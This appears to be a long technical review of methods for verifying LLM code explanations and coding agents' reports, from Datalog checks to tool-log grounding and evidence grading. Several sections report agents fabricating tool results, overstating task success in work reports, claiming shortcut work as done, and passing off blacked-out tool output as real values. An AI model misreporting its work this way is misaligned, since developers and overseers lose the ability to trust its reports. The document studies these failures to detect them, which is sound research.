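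A hint can also name a real but harmless feature of the code as the cause of a failed test. For example, the two comparisons in `month >= 1 && month <= 12` perform the same check as the range `1..12`. An analyser can rightly recommend the range as better style, but a hint that the comparisons caused the failure is false. In the same experiment, 32–74% of the feedback that came with a working fix mentioned problems unrelated to correctness.

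Artser and colleagues' assistant could run into this problem when it retrieves another student's solution. If that solution has `total = total + x` where the current student wrote `total += x`, a plain comparison marks the line as faulty. The assistant then prompts GPT-4o to explain why the error occurs there, even though the line is correct. A simple safeguard would be to replace only that line with the retrieved version and rerun the failing test. If the test still fails in the same way, the hint should not present the line as the cause.

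Hints about the student's thinking are harder to check. A trace of `average_positive` shows that `count` increases for -2, but not whether the student thought that every number should count or just indented line 7 wrongly, because both mistakes produce the same program and trace.

One of Phung and colleagues' examples raises the same problem. A program meant to recognise palindromes reverses a list in place and then compares the list with itself, so it accepts "hq". The system's hint points to how Python passes lists to functions. That is relevant to the bug, but the student may know the rule and have forgotten to make a copy. A tutor can avoid guessing why the student made the mistake by describing what happened to the list and asking what the student expected.

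### Instructors as a last check

An instructor who reviews each hint could catch some of these errors, but only with enough time and attention, and cannot tell whether a plausible hint is true without reading the student's code. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with teaching experience review model-written feedback for 12 minutes each. In 54 of 178 cases (30%), the reviewer handled the feedback without clicking, selecting or pointing at anything in the student's code, though some may have read it, since it was on the screen.

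Tang and colleagues' system turns an instructor's correction into a rule for other submissions, with a condition and a change to make when the condition applies. In a study with 16 instructors, they compared it with a version that used plain-language rules. The system's feedback met 91% of the instructors' criteria, compared with 57% for the plain-language version. Instructors also repaired faulty rules correctly 77% of the time, compared with 32% for the plain-language version. These figures measure agreement with the instructors' wishes. A language model decides whether a rule's condition fits each new submission, so it can still apply a sound correction to the wrong student's program.

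## Translating an explanation into logic and checking it

Instructors and language models that check a hint have to judge prose, where a false step is easy to miss. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a model translate explanations into logic so that ordinary software could check the steps. The explanations came from an agent running on Google's Gemini models that answers questions about code by searching a codebase and reading files.

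### How the agent went wrong

Sistla and colleagues found three kinds of error in the agent's answers: false assumptions about what code means, missed conditions, and guesses about library functions.

The agent can misread code, as it did with a C++ function that searches a string for a character. The function's loop continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. C++ evaluates the left side of `&&` first, so the program reads `str[i]` before it checks that `i` is within the string. If the caller starts the search past the end of the string, that first read is out of bounds. In several runs, Gemini assumed that the length check protected the read and declared it safe.

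One function returns `x[index]` if `index < len`. The agent called this safe without considering that `index` could be negative or that `x` could be a null pointer. Sistla and colleagues present another answer, which mentions both problems, as an example of a correct explanation. But that answer also claims that `index < len` is true when `len` is negative and `index` is not. If `len` is -1 and `index` is 0, the condition is false because 0 is not less than -1. Even researchers who study such errors can overlook a false step in a mostly correct explanation.

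The agent made its guess about library functions when comparing two versions of a program. One runs a block of code if `session_input.has_value()` is true, the other if `IsEmpty(session_input)` is false. The agent called the versions equivalent because functions with these names are usually opposites. Sistla and colleagues then gave it the definitions. `has_value` returns a stored flag, while `IsEmpty` tests whether the message takes up zero bytes. If the flag is set but the message takes up zero bytes, the first version runs the block and the second skips it. Even with these definitions, the agent still called the versions equivalent.

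### Two conditions for a correct explanation

Sistla and colleagues call an explanation correct if two conditions hold, where the arrow means "implies":

1. What the code does ⇒ what the agent claims
2. What the agent claims ⇒ the property in question

The first condition requires the claims to be true, and the second requires them to be sufficient to prove the property. An explanation can meet one without the other. The function above does check `index` against `len`, but that check is not enough to make the read safe. Conversely, invented claims can logically imply the property.

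Sistla and colleagues check only the second condition and leave the first to future work. They also assume that the user supplies the property, which is easy for memory errors and much harder for open-ended questions.

They prefer checking a model's answer to putting the original question to a formal tool, because models are good at picking out the relevant code, need no build set-up and are less prone to being overly conservative than static analysis.

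### Facts, rules and a check by hand

The translated claims are in Datalog, a small logic language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Here is a fact about `average_positive`:

```
changes("count", 7).
```

This states that line 7 changes `count`. The word `changes` has no built-in meaning, and Datalog would accept `changes("count", 5)` just as readily. A rule derives new facts from existing ones:

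```
everyElement(v) :- changes(v, n), depends(n, 4).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `v` and `n` stand for any variable name and line number. `depends(n, 4)` means that line `n` has a direct control dependence on the loop in line 4, with no other condition in between. The rule means that variable `v` changes for every element if some line `n` changes `v` and depends directly on the loop. A Datalog engine applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. Sistla and colleagues used the Soufflé engine.

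Suppose that an explanation of the wrong average for `[4, -2, 6]` has to show that a variable in the final division changes for every element, whatever its sign:

```
explained() :- everyElement(v), uses(v, 8).
```

The table applies these two rules to a true and a false explanation.

| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Line 7 counts every element, so line 8 divides by too large a number | Line 6 adds every element, even -2, so line 8 divides too small a sum |
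| Fact 1 | `changes("count", 7)` | `changes("total", 6)` |
| Fact 2 | `depends(7, 4)` | `depends(6, 4)` |
| Fact 3 | `uses("count", 8)` | `uses("total", 8)` |
| First rule adds | `everyElement("count")` | `everyElement("total")` |
| Second rule adds | `explained()` | `explained()` |

Both explanations pass. The only false fact is `depends(6, 4)`. Line 6 depends directly on the test `x > 0` in line 5. If the model had written the true fact `depends(6, 5)` instead, the first rule would not apply and the false explanation would fail. So the check catches the false explanation only if the model describes line 6 correctly in Datalog after misreading it in prose.

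Program analysis normally extracts these facts from the source code in one step and draws inferences from them in a separate step, as *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes. In Sistla and colleagues' system, a language model writes the facts instead.

### Explaining uninitialised variables

Sistla and colleagues first tested the method on 20 randomly selected bugs from internal projects, all uses of uninitialized values detected by a sanitizer. The agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, explained each bug five times, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid.

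A model then translated each explanation in three steps. It collected any missing code, wrote out a path from the uninitialised value to its use, and turned that path into facts. Leaving out file names and line numbers, the facts had to fit this pattern:

uninitialized(x) ∧ flow(x, y) ∧ use(y)

In words, some value x is uninitialised, x flows to y, and the program uses y.

When the model translated each explanation once, the check confirmed 18 of the 88 valid explanations. The rest failed because the model had left out facts, even when the explanation contained them. Sistla and colleagues then had the model write the facts five times and pooled the results, which raised the number confirmed to 36. Those 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, the check confirmed 27 after a single translation.

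Even after pooling, 52 valid explanations remained unconfirmed. A developer could not treat a missing confirmation as a sign that an explanation was wrong.

### How precise the check is

Sistla and colleagues say their verifier has "perfect precision", meaning that an explanation that passes is certain to be valid. None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, but a verifier that wrongly passed one in five invalid explanations would still have about a 7% chance of rejecting all 12.

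The result is some evidence in the verifier's favor, because picking 36 of the 100 explanations at random would have had only about a 0.3% chance of avoiding all 12 invalid ones. However, that calculation treats the explanations as independent, and the invalid ones may come from a few bugs that are also hard to translate.

The bugs made the task easier too. The sanitizer had already detected the use of an uninitialised value in each program, so the conclusion of the logical argument was always true. As printed, the pattern also does not require y to be the variable in the sanitizer's report.

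Pooling facts from repeated translations can let a false explanation pass the check. Sistla and colleagues consider pooling safe because repeated translations only add missing facts and the formal check would catch any inconsistencies. But the pattern only tests whether certain facts exist, so an extra false fact can complete an argument but never invalidate one. For example, if one translation of the false explanation of `average_positive` contains `depends(6, 5)` and another contains `depends(6, 4)`, the pooled facts pass because no rule forbids the contradiction.

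The translation can also fill gaps in the explanation, because the prompt includes a warning that the explanation "may gloss over some details" and an instruction to add missing links from the code. A developer may then receive a confirmed explanation that does not contain the argument that passed the check. The check also does not cover false remarks outside the path, such as the claim about a negative `len`.

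The verifier's perfect precision therefore means only that when an explanation passes, the listed facts imply the property. A developer also needs to know whether those facts are true.

### Comparing two versions of a program

In the second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to decide whether the two programs in each of 20 hand-picked pairs were equivalent. It also wrote facts about how values flow through each program and which conditions control them. Soufflé then used these facts to check whether the variables of interest end up equivalent in both programs. Soufflé has no information about what library functions do, so it treats two calls as equal only if they have the same function name and equivalent arguments.

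| Agent's answer | Correct answer | Result of the check | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |

The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the check caught six of these errors. (The paper's text gives 12 confirmed answers for the 15 easier pairs, but its tables add up to nine.)

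In one of the six pairs, the original program stored an array's size after checking that it had obtained enough memory, and the new version stored it before checking. If the memory request fails, only the new version changes the stored size. The agent noticed the difference but assumed that the calling code would handle it. The facts the model wrote contradicted this answer, because storing the size depended on the memory check only in the original. This is good evidence that writing facts line by line can expose a mistake that the same model makes in prose.

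The check also caught the error about `has_value` and `IsEmpty`, but only because the names differ. For the same reason, it would have rejected a correct claim that two differently named functions are opposites.

The overall score is less impressive than it looks because the check answered "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs. A program that always gave this answer would also have caught all six errors. The check did better than that program only by approving three of the eight equivalent pairs.

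One of the three false rejections involved a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` and `else`, a change that the vocabulary of facts could not describe precisely enough. One of the two errors that the check missed arose because the agent had not read the definition of a function named `value`. The agent wrongly concluded that removing a call to this function changed the program, and the check had no more information than the agent.

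Sistla and colleagues chose 15 of the pairs because their facts could fully describe those pairs. All five of the check's own mistakes were on the other pairs, so it would probably do worse on code that hadn't been chosen this way.

As with the uninitialised variables, the model often left out facts on the first attempt. For seven pairs, at least one of three single attempts was incomplete. Asking the model up to five times for missing facts solved this, but a complete set can still contain false facts. The vocabulary even lets the model declare two differently named variables equivalent, which is part of what the check should establish.

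### Taking the facts from the code

To test the first condition, ordinary software would have to extract facts from the code and compare them with the model's. Sistla and colleagues suggest using a compiler or CodeQL, a tool that lets programmers query code as if it were a database. For `average_positive`, a parser would produce `depends(6, 5)` but not `depends(6, 4)`, which is enough to reject the false explanation above.

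*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to help maintainers decide which warnings from static analysers describe real defects in C and C++ programs. A model interprets each warning and cites the relations in the code that its interpretation depends on. Software then looks up those relations in a graph that Joern, a code analysis tool, built from the source. The system accepts the interpretation only if every cited relation holds and at least one involves the code in the warning. If this check fails, the model gets one chance to correct its citations. If it fails again, the system returns "uncertain".

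In one case, an analyser warned that a program might use part of a data structure before initialising it. The model's explanation was that a helper function initialises that part. The explanation cited two relations: the program passes this structure to the helper, and the helper passes the relevant part to an initialising function. If the helper had received a different structure, the explanation might have sounded just as good, but the first relation would have been false.

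Chen and colleagues measured the check's effect by switching it off. Without the check, GPT-5.5 accepted 14 of 43 false alarms about libtiff, an image library, as real defects, up from 4 with it. On a second set of warnings, it dismissed 3 of 23 real defects without the check, up from 1. The complete system was only slightly more accurate than LLM4SA, an older method without this check. When both used GPT-5.5, the complete system judged 77 of 87 warnings from real projects correctly, and LLM4SA judged 75 correctly.

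The check covers the cited relations but not the conclusion drawn from them. An explanation could correctly cite that `x` flows into `total` in line 6 and that `total` flows into the result in line 8, but falsely conclude that -2 lowers the sum. Both relations hold, but the explanation omits the condition in line 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretation can be wrong even when all its cited relations are right.

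A bounded model checker can test some of these conclusions by examining every execution in which no loop repeats more than a set number of times. *Viverra* (2026) describes a system that uses one to check assertions about newly generated code, so that developers can read verified statements about what the code does. In `average_positive`, the assertion `x > 0` immediately before line 6 would hold in every such execution, which rules out the claim that this line adds -2.

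These checks take more work than asking a model. Compilers and many analysers need the build set-up that Sistla and colleagues wanted to avoid, and someone has to define which facts matter for each kind of question. VulnSAGE covers only five kinds of defect. Its graph also has gaps where code uses macros, indirect function calls or external libraries, and a missing relation can keep a true explanation from passing the check as well as a false one.

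*NESA* (2024) analyzes a program without compiling it. A parser supplies facts about the program's syntax, and a language model supplies facts about its meaning. The parser's facts are reliable, but the model can still hallucinate.

### Structured explanations without a formal check

Satish Chandra, who worked on Sistla and colleagues' paper, later chose a less formal method in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026). Ugare and Chandra consider full formalisation impractical for arbitrary projects because it requires formally describing every language and framework involved, so they gave an agent a template to fill in with its premises, the path each test takes through the code, and a conclusion.

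The template helped the agent compare two Django patches meant to print a year as two digits. Without the template, the agent assumed that one patch called Python's built-in `format` function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the function and found that Django's own `format` takes precedence. That version expects a date and crashes when given a number.

On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at predicting whether both would get the same test results from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent needed 2.8 times as many steps. Ugare and Chandra write that the template keeps an agent from making unsupported claims, but no software checks what the agent enters. In the remaining errors on another set of patches, they found paths the agent had not traced and library functions whose behaviour it had guessed from their names. They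 scored only the final answers, so the improvement does not show how many of the written steps were true.

### Grading the evidence for each claim

Some claims cannot be checked formally, for example because a library's source code is unavailable. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) propose grading the evidence for and against each claim separately, as absent, weak or strong. A claim can have strong evidence on both sides, which means it is still in dispute.

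Their worked example is a program that handles payment requests with two invented libraries, one for parsing the request and one for checking its signature. An agent first reads the parser's documentation and records weak support for the claim that the parser is safe. It then finds that the payment code does not validate the fields it uses and that the signature check may not cover all the requirements, so the system sends the agent back to the parser with a narrower question. The agent finds a security advisory for the exact version in use, and the claim now has weak support and strong refutation.

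Grades can only rise, and each claim allows four increases, two for support and two for refutation, so the seven claims in the example allow at most 28 increases. Mitchell and Wang use this limit to prove that the process eventually stops. They do not prove that its conclusions are true. A grade based on a misread document would stay in place unless the system also allowed corrections.

They also propose recording what the evidence is based on, using five levels:

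| Level | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Model | The model's judgement alone |
| Located | A specific source that a person can look up |
| Applicable | A source confirmed to apply to this program, such as to the right library version |
| Corroborated | Several independent sources that agree |
| Checked | Inspection of the source code, a deterministic tool, a formal verifier or a human audit |

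The record stores the strength of evidence separately for each level, so a model's confident claim and a tool's weak finding cannot combine to look like strong, checked evidence. For example, a model's confident claim that `average_positive` adds -2 would count as strong support at the lowest level, while an execution trace showing that it doesn't would count as strong refutation at the highest. A reader who considers only checked evidence would see only the refutation.

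Mitchell and Wang have not built or tested their proposal, and a model would still decide how strong most of the evidence is. Five months later, *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same name to a different system, which they tested. In their system, ordinary software grades the claims. A claim is "filled" if it contains only text, "cited" if it refers to a file and line that exist, and "witnessed" if the software has reproduced the event by running the code. The software also rejects a final answer that contradicts the recorded results or leaves a required claim without enough evidence.

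He and colleagues had agents predict, without running the tests, whether patches would pass them. The table shows F1 scores for identifying bad patches in one of their two collections.

| Model | Plain agent | Ugare and Chandra's template | Graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.543 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.654 |

The graded system helped the weaker model considerably. He et al. do not claim an effect for Opus 4.8, and they ran the two comparison methods only once. The template alone made little difference to either model, although Ugare and Chandra had tested it on a somewhat different task.

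In this experiment, the highest grade a claim could get was "cited", which is a low bar. The statement that line 6 of `average_positive` adds -2 would get that grade because line 6 exists.

The "witnessed" grade is much harder to earn with a false claim. He and colleagues tested it on 142 faulty Java methods and their repaired versions. The software confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty methods. The agent also submitted supposed reproductions of the fault for 138 of the repaired methods, and the software rejected them all. Two forgeries the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the crash detector, but no agent produced anything like them.

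## Checking an answer against the record of the tools used

Translating an explanation into logic requires a vocabulary of facts for every kind of question. It takes much less work to search an agent's tool log for the details in its answer. The log records which tools the agent called, with what arguments, and what they returned. If the answer contains a function name, a file path or a number that no tool returned, the agent must have recalled it from training, worked it out or invented it. This check requires no second model and no description of what the code should do.

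Unlike an execution trace, a tool log contains the values of a program's variables only if the agent called a tool that printed them.

### A formula for grounded answers

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the check as a formula. For an answer a and a tool log τ, it is

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ).

Here ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) is the set of those in the tools' output. The symbol ∀ means "for all", so the whole answer fails if even one of its names, paths or numbers is missing from the output. AgentLTL, a language for rules about tool logs, can also express rules about the order of calls, such as that an agent must search before it answers.

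Their program finds file paths, function calls and identifiers in the answer by their spelling, skipping about 60 common words such as `import` and `json`. It does not extract numbers, although the definition includes them. It then collects the names in every file that the agent opened. A path that the agent saw only in a directory listing does not count, because the listing does not show what the file contains.

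Elkoussy and Perez tried the check on 160 questions about 16 open-source Python projects. Each question asked which file defines a certain function or class. Three models answered the questions, using tools to list directories and read files. The default prompt told them to look in the code instead of relying on memory. The strict prompt allowed them to mention only what they had read in an opened file; otherwise, they had to give a fixed reply saying they did not know. The table divides the answers from 1,917 runs by whether they were correct and whether they passed the check.

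| Model | Prompt | Passed, correct | Passed, wrong | Failed, correct | Failed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

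Using this check as a filter would discard nearly all the correct answers. The two larger models were right about half the time under the default prompt, but none of their correct answers passed. In many runs, the agent answered from the directory listing alone, which can be enough to guess the right file. Long answers also fail easily. One that failed mentioned 76 names, of which the agent had seen 53.

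Under the default prompt, 93% of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, that passed the check were wrong, compared with 84% of those that failed. Typically, the agent had opened the wrong file and then named it in the answer, which passed because the file's path was in the log. A few of the answers marked wrong may not be entirely wrong. For example, when asked where the class `ChargePoint` is defined, one agent named the file containing the base class of that name, but the answer key lists a version in an examples folder.

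For all three models, the strict prompt raised the share of answers that passed the check, but a refusal passes automatically because it contains no names to look up. Refusals made up 92% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71% of those from Gemma. The strict prompt did help Qwen3.5-397B, which opened an average of seven more files per run and raised its share of correct answers by 10 percentage points, but the check does not measure these improvements.

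Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the larger models often answer from memory. As support, they cite in their main text a fall in accuracy from 52.0% to 24.0% as projects become less popular. Their table shows the opposite, with 52.0% on the least popular projects and 24.0% on the most popular, so these figures are not evidence that the models relied on memory. Popular projects tend to be larger, which could explain the lower accuracy on them.

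They also compared the check with a model judge that read the whole tool log. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the check accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but two unrelated methods with these acceptance rates would agree on about 75%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09.

The judge did not require answers to pass the check, although Elkoussy and Perez write that it in effect treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. They report that the two methods agreed on 77.6% of answers, which is possible only if about 2.5% of all answers satisfied both. The judge therefore accepted more answers that failed the check (about 4%) than answers that passed it. One likely reason is that the judge could count a directory listing as evidence.

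### Cited lines and library names

Some systems require the model to cite a source for its answer. In the system that Arafat (2025) describes, a search retrieves pieces of source code that match a question, and a language model answers from them. The model must cite a file and a range of lines, such as `map.py:492-664`, and a program then checks that each cited range overlaps the retrieved code. This check catches crude inventions. Without the system, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent file, and Code Llama cited lines 800–850 of a file that ends at line 664.

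Arafat reports 92% citation accuracy and "zero hallucinations" on 180 questions about 30 Python projects, but both figures overstate the models' reliability. An answer counts as accurate if it has at least one valid citation. When the model cites nothing, the system adds the location of the top search result, which is always valid. The system added this citation to 32% of the answers that counted as accurate, so the models supplied a valid citation in only about 63% of all answers. The "zero hallucinations" figure covers only citations that had already passed the check. Across the six models, which had at most 13 billion parameters, 2–19% of answers contained unsupported claims or cited nonexistent code.

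An overlap of one line is enough. As with the "cited" grade in He and colleagues' system, the answer can still make a false claim about that line.

The search may improve the answers more than the check does, because a model that has the right file has less need to guess. About 62% of the questions needed code from several files, so the system also fetches files that the best matches import. This raised the share of these questions with complete citations from 58% to 82%. For a question about how a web library handles HTTP methods, the file that defines the error for a forbidden method rose from 18th place in the search results to third.

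A program can also check whether names exist in the library they supposedly come from. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, do this for generated Python code. Their checker parses the code, loads each library the code imports and lists the functions in that library. For example, it flags `pd.read_exel` because the data library pandas has no such function, and replaces it with the real name closest in spelling.

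The checker flagged 141 of 161 faulty snippets and none of 39 clean ones. With so few clean snippets, this result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. Khati and colleagues chose faulty snippets with the kinds of error that the checker targets, so it might find a smaller share of the errors in ordinary code.

It corrected 124 of the faulty snippets. In one failure, it turned `np.arrya` into `np.array` when the task called for an average, `np.mean`. The new line contained only real names but still did the wrong thing. The same lookup could check that the functions an explanation recommends exist, but not that they suit the task. It would accept the advice to call `isPresent()` on a string, from the review comment described at the start, because Java has a method of that name.

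In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) check names before an agent's tool call runs. They found that in 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent, 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls (8%) were based on a false assumption about the environment. Most of these calls referred to missing files or to Python modules and names that did not exist. One tried to import `env` from a module that contains only `Env`.

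StateMirror extracts such assumptions from each proposed call and looks them up in the repository. In a test on 2,508 calls, 94% of the calls it flagged were invalid, and it flagged about 72% of all the invalid calls. A lookup takes about 1.5 milliseconds. On 79 tasks in which the agent had made such mistakes, the warnings cut its running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks it solved.

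A function may exist even if it doesn't appear in the tool log, because the agent may never have seen it. Looking names up in the repository avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the agent had any evidence for what it wrote about the function.

### Recorded values, invented causes

Suppose an agent has traced `average_positive` on `[4, -2, 6]`, so its tool log contains every value from the run. The table shows how the check would treat four claims about that run if it also covered numbers.

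| Claim | Are all names and numbers in the log? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| "`counter` ends at 3" | No, `counter` does not occur | No |
| "`count` ends at 4" | Yes, `x` and `total` were both 4 | No |
| "`count` is 3 because `total` reached 10" | Yes | No |
| "The result is 1.67 too low" | No, 1.67 does not occur | Yes |

The check correctly rejects the first claim. It accepts the second because it looks for the number 4 anywhere in the log. A stricter version could match each value to its variable and line, which would show that `count` was never 4.

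That would not help with the third claim, because `count` did end at 3 and `total` did reach 10. The claim is wrong only in saying that `total` reaching 10 caused `count` to end at 3. On `[1, 1, 1]`, `total` reaches only 3 and `count` is 3 again. Looking up names and values in a log can expose invented names, but it can't refute a false cause. That requires changing the supposed cause and running the program again, or analysing which statements can affect `count`.

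The fourth claim shows the opposite error. The function returned 3.33 instead of 5, and the claim states the difference correctly, but the agent calculated that number, so it doesn't appear in any tool's output. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how badly a simple number check can perform. Agents answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and a monitor withheld any answer containing a number missing from the tools' output.

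With GPT-4o-mini, this rule withheld answers to 62 tasks. In a parallel run without the monitor, the agent got only 24% of these tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. Withholding as many answers at random would have stopped more errors. The rule had wrongly flagged list numbers and parts of dates, among other things, as unsupported values. The percentages are rough because they rely on a crude text comparison to identify wrong answers.

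Gurram's main scoring program, the validator, checks answers more carefully. It accepts averages, minimums, maximums and converted units, and it requires each value to come from a call with the right arguments. This is possible because the tools are simulated, which let Gurram compute the correct output for every task.

An answer can match the log even when the agent called the tool with the wrong arguments, so checking the arguments matters too. In one experiment, Gurram changed a single argument of the agent's first call just before it ran, for example from London to Manchester. The agent could have noticed the mistake in the result and repeated the call, but it rarely did, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Similarly, if a coding agent ran the tests in the wrong folder or on an old copy of the code, the test results in its report would still match the log.

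### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can also report a tool's result without having called any tool. Gurram's rule for fabricated tool use compares the final answer with the log of the agent's steps. A run counts as fabricated if two conditions hold:

- No tool returned any output.
- The final answer nevertheless states a result or an action that could only have come from a tool.

Empty answers, refusals, unfilled placeholders and statements of what the agent intends to do don't count.

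Gurram applied the rule to 13 models, most from 2024 and early 2025, with 200 runs for most models and 50 for three. The rule found no fabricated results from GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B. The fabrication rate was 8.0% for o3-mini, 14.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule missed about a third of the fabrications that a language model found when it judged 734 runs without a tool call. That judge agreed with 96% of the rule's positive results. No person has checked these labels.

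The program that ran the agents caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The program accepted the final answer and stopped before running the call, so the answer contained the result that the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A program that rejects any final answer written alongside a pending call would prevent most of these fabrications.

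Simulated tools do not seem to be the cause. In a pilot, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models confidently answered without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot used different tasks from the main experiment, so it does not confirm the rates above.

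Without the log, both text comparisons and people can easily miss fabricated results. On 306 tasks, a text comparison with the stored reference answers passed 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while the validator passed 5.6%. Many of the fabricated answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the text comparison. Three annotators labelled 100 runs without seeing the correct tool output, and their majority label differed from the validator's on 18. In eight of those runs, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

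*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares coding agents' claims of success with their logged test runs. The agents ran tests for 99.7% of requests. In 61.3% of requests, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. A second implementation of the same rules for reading the logs gave 56.3%, so even fixed rules leave room for interpretation.

Even when an agent truthfully reports that its tests passed, its work may be unsound. In the same study, a passing last test run was not associated with fewer "silent misses", which are problems that the agent neither solved nor mentioned. The tests may not cover these problems.

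*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looks for false reports more directly. It gives agents small repositories with a shortcut that only looks like finished work, then compares what an agent changed with what it reported. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agents and models tested never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so twice. When an agent claims that the tests pass, the assay also searches the command log for test runs.

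A rule in AgentLTL's style could state the minimum that such a claim requires:

G(edit → F pass).

G means "at every point in the log" and F means "at some later point", so the rule requires every edit to be followed at some point by a passing test run. It catches an agent that tests its code, changes it again and then reports the old result, but not one that runs only the easiest test.

Agents overstate their success much more often than they invent test runs. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Some of these claims may be true, because the count includes claims that go beyond what the log establishes. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a developer objected,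 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

In their main example, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The log recorded the edit, but the table-creating routine discarded every database command because each piece of text it read began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's report would pass both a name check and a check that the edit took place, and only running the program could refute it.

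Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. Simply asking a model to find unfaithful claims scored about 13 percentage points lower. Both methods use the language model GPT-6 Astra to make the comparison, so the detector can misread a log just as the agent can.

### Records that mislead

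All of these checks rely on the tool log being right, and a log can mislead if a tool fails without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions whose answers only a tool could supply, then made every tool return something unusable. The model never gave a dishonest answer under the main prompt when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of answers were dishonest when the tool reported "ok" and blacked out the value. In those answers, the model either stated a value without warning or gave a false reason for not having one.

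Some of these answers repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, for example by giving an account balance as "#Zx!!". Searching the log for the answer's details would not expose this, because the tool did return that text. Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering worked better. It reduced dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%.

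Test tools can cause the same confusion. Before version 3.12, Python's standard test runner, `unittest`, printed "OK" even if it found no tests to run. An agent's report of a successful test run would then have matched the log, even though no tests had run.

Even a tool that works correctly can describe its result badly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. An agent asked its date search for documents from 1920, of which the archive has 4,772. The tool returned at most 20 results and printed "Found 20 document(s)". The log didn't show the limit, so neither the agent nor anyone checking its answer against the log could tell that 4,752 documents were missing.

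Jeffries tested four such defects by giving three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same tool results in both the original wording and a repaired one. Some of the original texts came from the archive's own tools, and others were reconstructions. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that contained an unsupported claim. Each percentage is based on 120 answers.

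| Defect in the tool's output | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have searched the full text but stopped after a million characters | 100% | 8% |
| Gives the number of results returned as the number found | 62% | 0% |
| Presents an estimated page number as exact | 100% | 20% |
| Gives a document number without naming the numbering system | 100% | 94% |

The effect on model judges was even clearer. For each of the first three defects, Jeffries wrote ten false answers, such as that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three model judges then decided whether the tool's output supported each answer. They accepted the false answer in all 90 cases with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the repaired wording.

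Asking the judges whether an answer was correct, not just supported, did not make up for the missing facts. In a further test by Jeffries, on 46 false answers that agents had actually written, judges who were asked this question without the missing facts still accepted the answers 98% of the time. When they had the facts but were asked only whether the answer was supported, they accepted 61% of the time. With both changes, they rejected every answer.

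The cases came from known defects, so the percentages do not measure how common such defects are. The repaired wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, which may account for part of the improvement.

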